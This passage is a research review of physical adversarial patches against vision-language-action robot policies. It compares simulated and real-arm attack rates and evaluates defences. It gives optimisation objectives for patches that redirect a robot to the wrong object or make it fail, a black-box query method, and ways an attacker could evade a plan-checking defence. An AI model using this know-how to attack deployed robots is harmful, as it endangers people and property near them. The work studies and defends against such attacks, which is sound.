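| Classifier (Athalye and colleagues) | carried around the object | over a whole 3D-printed turtle or baseball | name the object | redirection | 83% | 82 of 100 (73–88%); 59 of 100 (49–68%) |
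| *TRAP*, bare patch | two, fixed | 20 × 20 cm | take a knife, not a carrot | redirection | 75% | 5 of 15 (15–58%) |
| *TRAP*, tablecloth | two, fixed | 57 × 43 cm, objects on top | take a knife, not a carrot | redirection | none | 19 of 50 (26–52%); 17 of 50 (22–48%) |
| Ye and colleagues | fixed | flat, on a wall | take a watch, not a toy bee | redirection | 51% | 8 of 15 (30–75%) |
| Lee and colleagues | wrist | over a whole cube or cylinder | reach the wrong object | redirection | 74% | 71 of 120 (50–68%) |
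| Classifier, same photographs | carried around the object | as above | name the object | failure | 99% | 98 of 100 (93–99%); 90 of 100 (83–94%) |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | one, fixed | size not given | place vegetables, turn a pot upright | failure | 100% | about 43 of 100 (34–53%) |
| Patch made from the start of a run (2026) | one, fixed | 18 cm | put a bottle in a pot, move a toy tiger | failure | 59–81% | 90 of 100 (83–94%) |
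| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | not given | size not given | grasp, place, manipulate | failure | 14–94% | every run, three repeats |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | one, fixed | size not given | put bread in a basket | failure; arm stops in the real test | 79–100% | demonstration |

Comparing simulated and real attack rates shows how much of an attack is lost on a real robot only if the policy, task, pattern and outcome measure are the same in both. Lee and colleagues come closest to meeting this condition. They tested the same four combinations of attacker's object and target in both settings, and their redirection rate fell from 74% in simulation to 59% on the real robot. *TRAP* used the same policy and outcome measure in both settings, but its real task and patch differed from those it simulated. In the 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues, the robot, scenes and tasks all differed between simulation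 and the real world.

None of the counted trials on real arms included an unoptimised printed patch as a control. This matters most in the failure rows, because any strange sheet might cause some failures. The table also has no test of a flat printed patch in front of a real wrist camera, since its only wrist camera was tested with textured solid objects. The nearest evidence is the 25 cm sheet in *One Patch, Many Policies*, which was tested in simulation.

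### From 100% in the simulator to 43% on an arm

To pull each of OpenVLA's action numbers towards the far end of its range, Wang and colleagues average over its 256 bins, weighted by the network's probabilities, and penalise the distance between that average and the far end:

$$L = \sum_i \Big( \sum_{b=1}^{256} p_{i,b}\,\frac{b}{256} - y_i \Big)^2$$

Here $p_{i,b}$ is the probability of bin $b$ for action number $i$, and $y_i$ is the end of the range farther from the correct action, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The patches were made on images of real robots and tested in the LIBERO simulator. When they targeted the three movement numbers, OpenVLA failed 78.8% of rollouts with an ordinary classifier loss, which only pushes the network away from the correct bin, and 100% with the far-end loss.

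The simulated tests strongly favoured the attacker. The patch covered 5% of the image. For each group of tasks, Wang and colleagues pasted it where it would hide no important object, without turning or tilting it. They had optimised the patch under random turns and shears, but not changes of size.

For the physical test, they printed a patch and placed it in view of a UR10e industrial arm with an over-the-shoulder webcam. They did not adapt the patch to that camera or printer. The supplement lists four tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot in a bowl, and turning a pot upright. Across 100 trials, the average failure rate was 43%, and the arm made the same kind of erratic movements as in simulation.

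The researchers left out cases that the robot could not manage without the patch. If they screened every trial this way, the printed patch caused all of the 43% failure rate. If they only chose tasks the robot can usually do, some of those failures would have happened anyway. The simulated 100% failure rate includes the 23.5% of rollouts that OpenVLA fails without a patch, though this hardly matters when every rollout fails.

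The 57-point drop therefore combines the effects of a new robot, new scenes, printing, real light and an unadapted patch, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Redirecting a robot through its own reasoning

Some VLA models produce an intermediate result before they act, and *TRAP* attacks this step. GraspVLA draws a box around the target object and then works out a grasp. MolmoAct draws the path the hand should take, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words.

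Huang and colleagues first tested whether the reasoning step matters by giving GraspVLA the reasoning from one task and the instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of rollouts and never completed the task in the instruction. For MolmoAct the figures were 12.9% and 16.3%, so the reasoning and the instruction had about equal influence.

The attack then optimises a patch with four terms:

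$$L = L_{\text{reasoning}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{action}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{content}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{TV}}$$

The reasoning term is smallest when the policy, asked for the carrot, produces the reasoning it would produce if asked for the knife. The action term does the same for movements. The target reasoning and movements come from undisturbed runs in which the same policy was asked for the other object. The other two terms, which were not used in the simulated tests, make the patch look like an ordinary picture and keep it smooth.

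Each task had its own patch, made from 25 arrangements of the objects. The table shows the share of simulated rollouts that ended with the attacker's task complete.

| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Optimised on actions only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised on reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Optimised on both | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |
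| Both, ten new arrangements | 48.0% | 31.6% | 75.2% |

Against GraspVLA, the patch that targeted only movements never worked, while the one that targeted only reasoning did almost as well as the one that targeted both. With the reasoning-only patch, InstructVLA output the attacker's subtask, but the arm then repeated one movement over and over.

The real tests used GraspVLA on a Franka arm. With the bare 20 cm patch flat on the table, the attacker's reasoning replaced the model's own for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials (95% interval 62% to 96%). The arm picked up the knife in 5 of the 15. The upper end of the 95% interval for that rate is 58%, below the 75% seen in simulation, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

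Huang and colleagues found two main causes of the failures. Large arm movements changed the image until it no longer resembled those used to optimise the patch. In several trials, GraspVLA drew its box around the patch instead of the knife, perhaps because the patch had taken on some of the knife's texture. They also note that GraspVLA generates movements from random starting numbers, so the same image can lead to different movements.

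The tablecloth version, with objects standing on it, did no worse than the bare patch. It succeeded in 19 of 50 trials with the pattern optimised pixel by pixel and 17 of 50 with the smoother one. But the cloth has about six times the area of the bare patch, and objects that cover part of a patch can still weaken the attack. In simulation, hiding a tenth of the patch at its edge left GraspVLA's redirection rate at 8.6%, and hiding a tenth at the centre brought it to zero. The corresponding rates for InstructVLA were 62.9% and 20.0%.

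### What "physical" means in the black-box results

*When Robots Obey the Patch* studies an attacker who has the weights of one policy, OpenVLA, and wants to disrupt others. Its method, UPA-RFAS, relies on the policies having similar visual features. A linear map from OpenVLA's features explained about 65% of the variation in another policy's features, so a patch that pushes OpenVLA's features far from normal should do the same to the other policy's.

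The optimisation alternates between two stages. It first makes an invisible change to each image, of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, that weakens the patch. It then improves the patch against these hardened images. The objective rewards patches that cause large and consistent shifts in the features, draw the policy's attention, and move their own features away from the meaning of the instruction.

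Only the feature part of the attack clearly matters. Removing it raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate under attack from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the hardening stage, the attention term or the meaning term changed the rate by at most 2 percentage points, which is within the noise for 400 rollouts.

Both the "simulated" and the "physical" results come from rollouts in the LIBERO simulator. A "simulated" patch was made on simulated images with a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO, while a "physical" patch was made on photographs of real robots with the original OpenVLA. Wang et al. and *Hidden in Plain Sight* both use the terms this way. The table shows average task success rates, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

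| Policy tested in the simulator | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (weights known) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group of tasks | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The black-box rows have no random patch for comparison, so π0 might have lost some of the 6 to 8.5 points with any patch.

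The paper gives two reasons why physical transfer is harder. Real scenes contain more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, so a patch has to work on a wider range of images. Real robots also smooth their trajectories and have mechanical slack, which can partly make up for a bad decision. The second reason may well hold for real arms, but it can't explain the gaps in the table, because the tests used no real arm. A simpler explanation is that only the patches made from simulated images were tested on the kind of images they were made from.

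The real-robot tests covered three tasks, each apparently run three times with the patch in different places. The robot failed every run. If there were nine runs in total, the true failure rate could still be as low as about 70%. The paper calls this assessment qualitative, and it included no comparison runs with an ordinary sheet in place of the patch.

### A natural-looking patch that stops the arm

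The patches so far look like coloured noise, or at best like a smooth abstract picture. DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, starts from an ordinary image and lets an image-generating diffusion model redraw it. The program adds noise to a compressed version of the image and then removes the noise in small steps. After each step it nudges the result towards the attacker's action:

$$z_{t-1} = \text{denoise}\big(0.8\,z_t + 0.2\,z_t^{\text{clean}}\big) - s\,g_t$$

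Here $z_t$ is the compressed image at step $t$, and $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ is what it would have been without the attack. Using $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ keeps the patch from drifting too far from a natural picture. The nudge has direction $g_t$ and size $s$.

An attacker with the policy's weights computes $g_t$ as a gradient. One without them tries $K$ random variations $\varepsilon_k$ and records the loss $L_k$ that each produces:

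$$g_t \approx \frac{c}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k - b)\,\varepsilon_k$$

The constant $c$ depends on the noise level, and $b$ is a baseline that reduces the estimate's variance. Each update moves the patch away from variations that raised the loss. With 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, one patch takes about 205,000 queries, which is feasible on a downloaded copy of a policy but not on a robot at work.

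In the simulator, white-box patches made OpenVLA fail every rollout. Black-box patches made it fail 86.0% of rollouts when they were made from simulated images and 79.3% when made from real ones. Even before optimisation, the natural-looking picture raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so about a quarter of the black-box effect came from putting any such picture in view.

The physical test used a Franka arm and one fixed camera, and the task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, continued when the patch was gone, and stopped again when it returned. In another version, the arm moved forward when it should not have. The main text doesn't give the number of trials, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The repeated stopping and restarting makes coincidence unlikely, but an ordinary sheet held in the same place might also have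 disrupted the policy.

Making the arm stop is a convenient goal for an attacker. The camera image barely changes while the arm stands still, so a patch that works once will probably keep working. Every other goal moves the arm or the objects, so the patch has to work on new images.

### Which losses have been measured one at a time

Several experiments changed a single condition and left the rest alone. Almost all of them ran in a simulator.

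| What changed | Where | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size in the image, 10% down to 3% | *When Robots Obey the Patch*, simulated | robot's success rose from 21% to 80% |
| Viewing angle, face-on to steep | Lee and colleagues, simulated | flat patch's redirection fell from 73% to 11% |
| A tenth of the patch's edge hidden | *TRAP*, simulated | redirection of GraspVLA fell to 9%, against 75% on average with nothing hidden |
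| Light, steady to changing | Lee and colleagues, real arm | redirection fell from 52% to 35% |
| Different training of the same policy | *TRAP*, simulated | redirection of MolmoAct fell from 48% to 18% |
| Wording of the instruction | *TRAP*, simulated | InstructVLA fell from 67% to 25%; MolmoAct stayed at about 71% |
| Printed colours | no robot study | unknown |
| The robot's own smoothing | no robot study | unknown |

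Viewpoint explains less of the loss in the real tests than one might expect, because the cameras in the tests by Wang and colleagues and in *TRAP* stood still. A patch on the table kept the same size and angle in the image unless the arm covered it. The attack can still weaken if that size or angle differs from the one used for optimisation. Size matters a lot. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, white-box patches that filled 1% of the image or less had a modest effect, while patches that filled 2% made the robot fail 77% of rollouts and those that filled 5% made it fail 99%. Mounting the camera twice as far away cuts the patch to a quarter of its area in the image, which alone could undo most of an attack.

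There is only indirect evidence on how much printed colour matters. Wang and colleagues put the patched images through heavy JPEG compression, blurring, added noise and a reduction to as few as 8 levels per colour channel, and report that the attack still worked against most of these filters. The pattern therefore probably doesn't depend on exact colours, but none of the filters shifts hues as a printer does. In *TRAP*, the reasoning went wrong at least once in 13 of 15 trials, which suggests that the pattern still affected the model after printing and that most of the loss in attack success came later in the run. A random printed patch would have shown how often GraspVLA's reasoning goes wrong for other reasons.

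Changing the policy is the only factor that can remove nearly all of the attack's effect by itself. With the same patch made from simulated images, OpenVLA had a success rate of 0.5% and π0 had 86%, without any printing, lighting changes or camera movement. In the supplement by Wang and colleagues, patches made on OpenVLA similarly raised LLaRA's failure rates by at most 6 to 15 points, depending on task difficulty. An attacker who can't get the robot's exact model may lose more of the attack's effect from that than from anything that happens to the printed patch.

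Estimates of how much of the attack a robot's body absorbs are mostly guesswork. In simulation, Wang and colleagues made patches that force a single action number to zero. Forcing any of the three movement numbers made OpenVLA fail at least 99% of rollouts. Forcing one of the rotation numbers made it fail 67.6%, and only 37.4% on the Object tasks, because grasping those objects doesn't require that rotation. So a task can tolerate a wrong output indefinitely if it doesn't depend on that output. A real arm's controller adds smoothing on top of this. Wiyatno and Xu's drone was often carried past the poster by its momentum, which hints that such effects matter, though blur and reflections may also have weakened that attack.

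### Robot against classifier

In the best-matched comparison, redirection attacks lose a similar amount of success against a real robot and against a classifier. Lee and colleagues' textured objects fell from 74% in simulation to 59% on a real arm, and the classifier objects fell from 83% to an average of 71%. Both attacks covered a whole solid object and allowed for a moving camera. Flat patches did worse on real arms, at 33% to 53%, but there is no classifier success rate to compare them with, because Brown and colleagues only demonstrated their printed toaster sticker and did not count how often it worked.

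The percentages are similar, but they measure different kinds of success. An attack on a classifier only has to work in one photograph, while an attack on a robot has to keep it on the wrong course for a whole task. The turtle was classified as a rifle in 82% of photographs, so it would be classified as a rifle in ten photographs in a row about 14% of the time, assuming the photographs are independent. By that standard, success in 59% of whole rollouts is a stronger result than success in 82% of single photographs. *TRAP* reports both measures for one robot. The patch fooled the robot on at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, and 5 of the 15 ended with the knife in the gripper.

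Printed objects made classifiers give a wrong label in 98% and 90% of photographs. Only the 2026 patch made from the start of a run caused failures as often on a real arm, and that robot already failed 35 of 100 trials with no patch. Wang and colleagues reported a far lower rate, 43%.

In other respects a robot is easier to attack than a classifier. The classifier labelled the turtle without its pattern correctly in all 100 photographs, so the attack had to overturn a reliable answer. OpenVLA fails almost a quarter of its simulated rollouts even without an attack, and its errors don't have to be in a particular direction to ruin a task. When Cheng and colleagues blurred the images that LLaRA received, its average failure rate rose from 14.0% to 60.8%. Noise raised it to 43.8%. Their tests all ran in simulators, although the paper's title refers to physical vulnerabilities. Blur harms classifiers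 too, but a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, while a robot that has knocked over the can has to continue from there.

Unoptimised patches can also substantially lower a robot's success rate. A random sheet under the target object reduced FastWAM's simulated successes by about a third, whereas random noise never hid a person from the detector in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

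A patch weakened by real-world conditions may still stop a robot. In *TRAP*, MolmoAct mostly followed the user's instructions when the patch filled about 1.9% of the image. At 2.6% the arm hardly moved, and only larger patches turned it towards the attacker's object. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with viewing angle, as steep views reduced their flat patch's redirection rate far more than the failure rate it caused.

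## Can several changing views help a robot resist a patch?

Moving the camera or adding a second one seems to make the attack harder, because one printed pattern then has to work in many views. If a patch fooled any single view 70% of the time and the views were independent, it would fool three views at once about 34% of the time (0.7³).

Views of the same patch aren't independent, and an attacker can optimise one pattern on all of them together. *One Patch, Many Policies* does this for a third-person camera and a wrist camera.

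A robot policy also merges its images into one action, so a patch can succeed without fooling each view separately. A second camera would help most if the policy had learned to discount a view that contradicts the other. Ordinary demonstrations do little to teach this, because their views always agree.

### Three cameras in a row

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) tested both sides of this argument on a set-up modelled on the front of a self-driving car. Three webcams stood in a row, 70 cm apart, facing a monitor that displayed the patches. Each webcam fed its own copy of the detector YOLOv3. When the monitor was 1 metre away, the outer cameras saw it from about 35 degrees to the side. A patch counted as fooling a camera if that camera's detector reported the attacker's chosen object with a score above 50%.

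One paper compared an older method, which shifts, turns and shears a flat picture, with a new one, which renders the patch on a three-dimensional object from three camera positions at every step. The older method's patches fooled at least one camera in 51% of tests and all three in 22%, compared with 71% and 33% for the new method. A version of the new method that rendered only one view per step fooled all three cameras in 26% of tests, although the paper gives 22% in one place.

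Optimising over the views together helped the attacker, but the extra cameras still offered some protection. Of the patches that fooled at least one camera, 43% fooled all three with the older method, 38% with single-view rendering and 46% with joint optimisation. A system that required all three cameras to agree would have stopped more than half of these patches.

Turning the surface hurt the older patches much more. When patches were rendered on a billboard at random angles, the older method's success rate at making all three detectors report a person fell from 48% to 3%. The new method still reached 22%, but it had trained on that billboard.

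These cameras stood still, and the detectors never combined their images, so the experiment can't show how a robot policy would behave.

### Two views on a robot

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked policies that use one or two cameras. Their patches distort the features that the visual encoder extracts from an image and passes to the rest of the model. OpenVLA, which uses a single fixed camera, failed every simulated rollout. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which add a wrist camera, failed 64.8% and 46.1% of theirs, respectively.

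They suggest the additional views may have helped, but the policies also differ in other ways. The patches for all three policies contained shapes like a robot arm, and they suspect the encoders have overfitted to arms because third-person training images nearly always show one. π0 saw wrist images from the start of its robot training, which may have made it less sensitive to such shapes. The test also pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, which a single printed sheet can't do.

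A later attack weakened the case for extra views. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, optimised patches to attract the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to an action. With these patches, OpenVLA-OFT failed 97.7% of simulated rollouts and π0 failed 62.6%, compared with 19.7% and 19.2% with random patches.

The clearest evidence that a second view helps comes from the tablecloth experiment, in which one clean view was usually enough for the robot to succeed. A wrist camera should therefore help most when the patch is rarely in its view.

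### What the tested defences achieved

Researchers have also built defences for robot policies. *TRAP* proposes a program that checks the policy's stated plan against the instruction. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cleans up suspicious parts of the image while the robot works. Xu and colleagues retrain the visual encoder, as do Yin and Zhang.

The table gives task success before and after each defence. Every row uses a different attack, so the rows don't rank the defences.

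| Defence | Success under attack | Success with no patch | Attacker adapted to the defence | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check, *TRAP* | not reported | not reported; rejects 13% to 23% of ordinary plans | no | fixed |
| Image clean-up, Zhu and colleagues | 0% → 53% | 69% → 68% | no | one, fixed |
| Encoder retraining, Xu and colleagues | 0% → 34% | 75% → 73% | none reported | one, fixed |
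| Attention-protecting retraining, Yin and Zhang, simulated | 0% → 74% | 77% → 77% | yes, with the same loss | one, fixed |
| The same, on a real arm | 23% → 67% | 72% before; not measured after | yes, by the paper's general protocol | one fixed, one on the wrist |

### Checking the plan against the instruction

The attack in *TRAP* changes the plan that a reasoning policy produces before it acts. If the user asked for the carrot and the plan points to the knife, a separate program can detect the mismatch. For GraspVLA, an object detector finds the object named in the instruction, and the program compares its position with the box in the plan. For MolmoAct, the program checks whether the planned path fits the detected object. For InstructVLA, a small text model measures how closely the written subtask matches the instruction in meaning.

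Huang and colleagues compared these checks with GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model. The last column below is calculated from the differences they published.

| Policy | Ordinary plans accepted | Attacked plans rejected | Time per check | GPT-5: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 87.0% | 92.5% | 202 ms | 75.0% / 93.8% |
| MolmoAct | 77.0% | 87.4% | 114 ms | 82.8% / 79.4% |
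| InstructVLA | 86.1% | 91.9% | 2.6 ms | 95.5% / 100% |

The false alarms are a bigger problem than the missed attacks. If the rates apply to single plans and a task needs ten of them, GraspVLA would get through only 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25% of ordinary tasks without a false alarm. Requiring at least three of five plans to fail the check before raising the alarm would cut false alarms to about 2% per group of five and still catch more than 99% of attacks. That assumes errors are independent, but a detector that misses the carrot in one image will probably miss it in the next.

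An attacker who knows about the check has at least two ways around it. A patch could also fool the object detector, since both programs process images of the same scene. Or it could disturb the robot's movements without changing the plan. The second method looks weak for redirecting the robot, because patches optimised on actions alone rarely worked in the paper's tests. But an attacker who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need to change the plan.

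### Cleaning up the image while the robot moves

The method of Zhu and colleagues needs no training. Every 20 control steps, it does the following:

1. It finds regions that have held the policy's attention for a long time, and discounts those where the robot's own arm should appear, given its joint angles.
2. It tries nine edits on each region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the policy on each edited image.
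3. It keeps the edit that draws the most attention away from the region and makes the policy surer of its action, provided that a different kind of edit leaves the policy looking at the rest of the scene in a similar way. If no edit qualifies, the image stays as it is.

The program then applies the chosen edit to the following images until the next decision.

Against Wang and colleagues' 2024 far-end attack, OpenVLA's success rose from 0% to 52.9%. Against three other attacks, it reached between 38% and 55%. The success of a second policy, NORA, rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%, which is within the noise for 240 rollouts. Without a patch, NORA's success was 61.3%.

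The defence reduces success only slightly on average, as the table shows, but the drop is larger on long tasks. Without a patch, success on these tasks fell from 50% to 30%, though in only 20 rollouts. It also fell by 25 points with a plain grey patch and with a scrambled one, in 60 rollouts each. The defence probably damages useful parts of the image occasionally, and it has more chances to do so during a long task.

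Each full decision also took 5.9 seconds on a high-end graphics card. A simulator pauses during that time, but a real robot would have to stop or keep acting on an old decision.

A wrist camera would be harder for this method than the test was, because Zhu and colleagues fixed each patch at one position in the image and the defence relies on that stability. It detects attention that stays in one place and keeps treating the same region between decisions. When they made the program choose the region again at every step, success under attack fell to 4.2%.

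If the 60-degree camera used earlier is 50 cm above the table and moves sideways at 0.25 m/s, a patch shifts 97 pixels, almost half the width of the image, in the second between two full decisions. By then the edit would cover bare table or the can instead of the patch. Shifting the edited region to match the camera's motion might fix this, since the robot tracks how its hand moves, but nobody has reported testing that.

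### Retraining the encoder

Xu and colleagues retrain only the visual encoder and leave the rest of OpenVLA unchanged. The new encoder $E'$ minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E'(v) - E(v) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E'(v \oplus \delta) - E(v) \rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the original encoder, $v$ is a clean image and $v \oplus \delta$ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the encoder's behaviour on clean images, and the second teaches it to ignore the patch. The program keeps optimising the patch during training and restarts it from random colours every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder meets many patterns.

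The retraining almost removed the harm from random patches. With a random patch in view, OpenVLA's average failure rate fell from 46.7% to 27.2%, about the same as the retrained policy's 26.8% with no patch. With optimised patches, the retrained policy still failed 61% to 78% of rollouts across three attacks, and about nine in ten of the long tasks. The main text doesn't describe any patches made against the retrained encoder itself, so the defence may be weaker than these rates suggest.

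Yin and Zhang also retrain the encoder, but they protect the attention that leads to the robot's actions as well. A frozen copy of the policy receives clean images from four consecutive steps, while the copy in training receives the same images with a patch. Four loss terms train the second copy to match the first in its features, the attention it pays to each part of the image when choosing an action, the relations between regions that matter for the instruction, and the way its attention shifts from one step to the next.

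The attention term provides most of the protection against the patch. Without it, the policy failed 87.5% of rollouts under attack, compared with 25.9% for the full method. The attention term alone was not enough, because the policy then failed 33.5% of rollouts with no patch and 54.4% under attack.

Unlike the other groups, Yin and Zhang let the attacker adapt by optimising new patches with the gradients of the retrained encoder. These raised the failure rate to only 25.9%, compared with 24.1% for a random patch and 23.3% for no patch. A gain of less than two points over a random patch is surprisingly small for an attacker with full access. The defence may be that good, but the new patches were still optimised to attract attention, which the retraining teaches the encoder to resist. Patches re-optimised on the robot's movements would be a harder test, though the paper describes re-optimisation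 only for its own attack.

Its comparison with the older defence also seems to contain a copying error. In two of the four task groups, the failure rates it gives for that defence under older attacks match those of Xu and colleagues to the decimal. In the other two, some of their numbers are listed under the wrong attack.

The real-robot test was the largest in this literature, with 100 trials for each of five tasks under four conditions. The tasks included opening a drawer, pouring a liquid and stacking cubes. The original policy succeeded in an average of 71.6% of trials with no patch and 23.0% with the printed patch. With the patch, average success was 40.6% using the older defence and 67.4% using the new one.

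The four conditions didn't include the retrained policy without a patch, so the effect of retraining on ordinary tasks with the real arm is unknown. They also didn't include any policy with an ordinary printed sheet, so it is unknown how much of the original drop came from the pattern.

It is also unclear how much the wrist camera mattered. The robot had one, but the paper attributes the remaining failures to the limits of a single view, and it tested the defence in simulation on OpenVLA, which takes one image. The optimisation varied the patch's size only by a factor of 0.85 to 1.15, far less than its apparent size changes as the robot's hand approaches. A patch optimised for the whole approach might have done better against the defence.

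### A guarantee with a size limit

A certified defence comes with a proof that holds, within stated limits, for every pattern an attacker might print, so adapting the patch to the defence doesn't help within those limits. *CertVLA* (2026) covers both an external and a wrist camera. It assumes nothing about the patch's colours, position or physical distortion, but requires the patch to fit inside a square of at most $P$ by $P$ pixels in each protected image.

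On a wrist camera, whether that condition holds depends on where the hand is. With a focal length of $f$ pixels, a face-on patch of side $s$ exceeds the limit when the camera comes closer than $fs/P$. If $P$ = 32, for example, a 10 cm patch would break the condition within 61 cm of the camera used earlier, or within 86 cm if the patch were turned by 45 degrees, because its corners stick out further. The guarantee would not cover the rest of the hand's approach. Setting $P$ high enough for the closest view would restore the guarantee, but the policy would have to cope with losing a much larger part of the picture.

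### What a fair test should report

A robustness test for a policy with a wrist camera should report the following, whether the subject is an attack or a defence:

- Success with no patch, with an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place, and with the optimised patch. A test of a defence needs all three with the defence on and off. A photograph of a robot arm would be a useful second control.
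- Results by viewing angle and distance, with the patch's size in pixels and the share of images in which each camera saw it. A good average may only mean that the wrist camera rarely looked at the patch.
- In simulation, one sheet placed in the scene and rendered with a depth test for every camera, instead of a separate patch pasted into each image.
- Whole-task outcomes, with the failure rate and the redirection rate given separately. Per-frame scores and detector accuracy can accompany them but not replace them.
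- For a defence, patches re-optimised against it with more than one loss, including a loss on the robot's actions, and over the full range of views that the hand passes through.
- The number of trials behind each figure.

The last item limits the others. A test needs about 93 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 50%, and about 360 to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. Testing an optimised and an unoptimised patch at four distances and three angles gives 24 conditions, which need about 2,200 trials even for the larger fall. Most groups would have to run these tests in simulation and check a few of the conditions on a robot. Yin and Zhang did run 2,000 real trials, varying the camera's view and its distance from the object from trial to trial, but they published only averages for each task.
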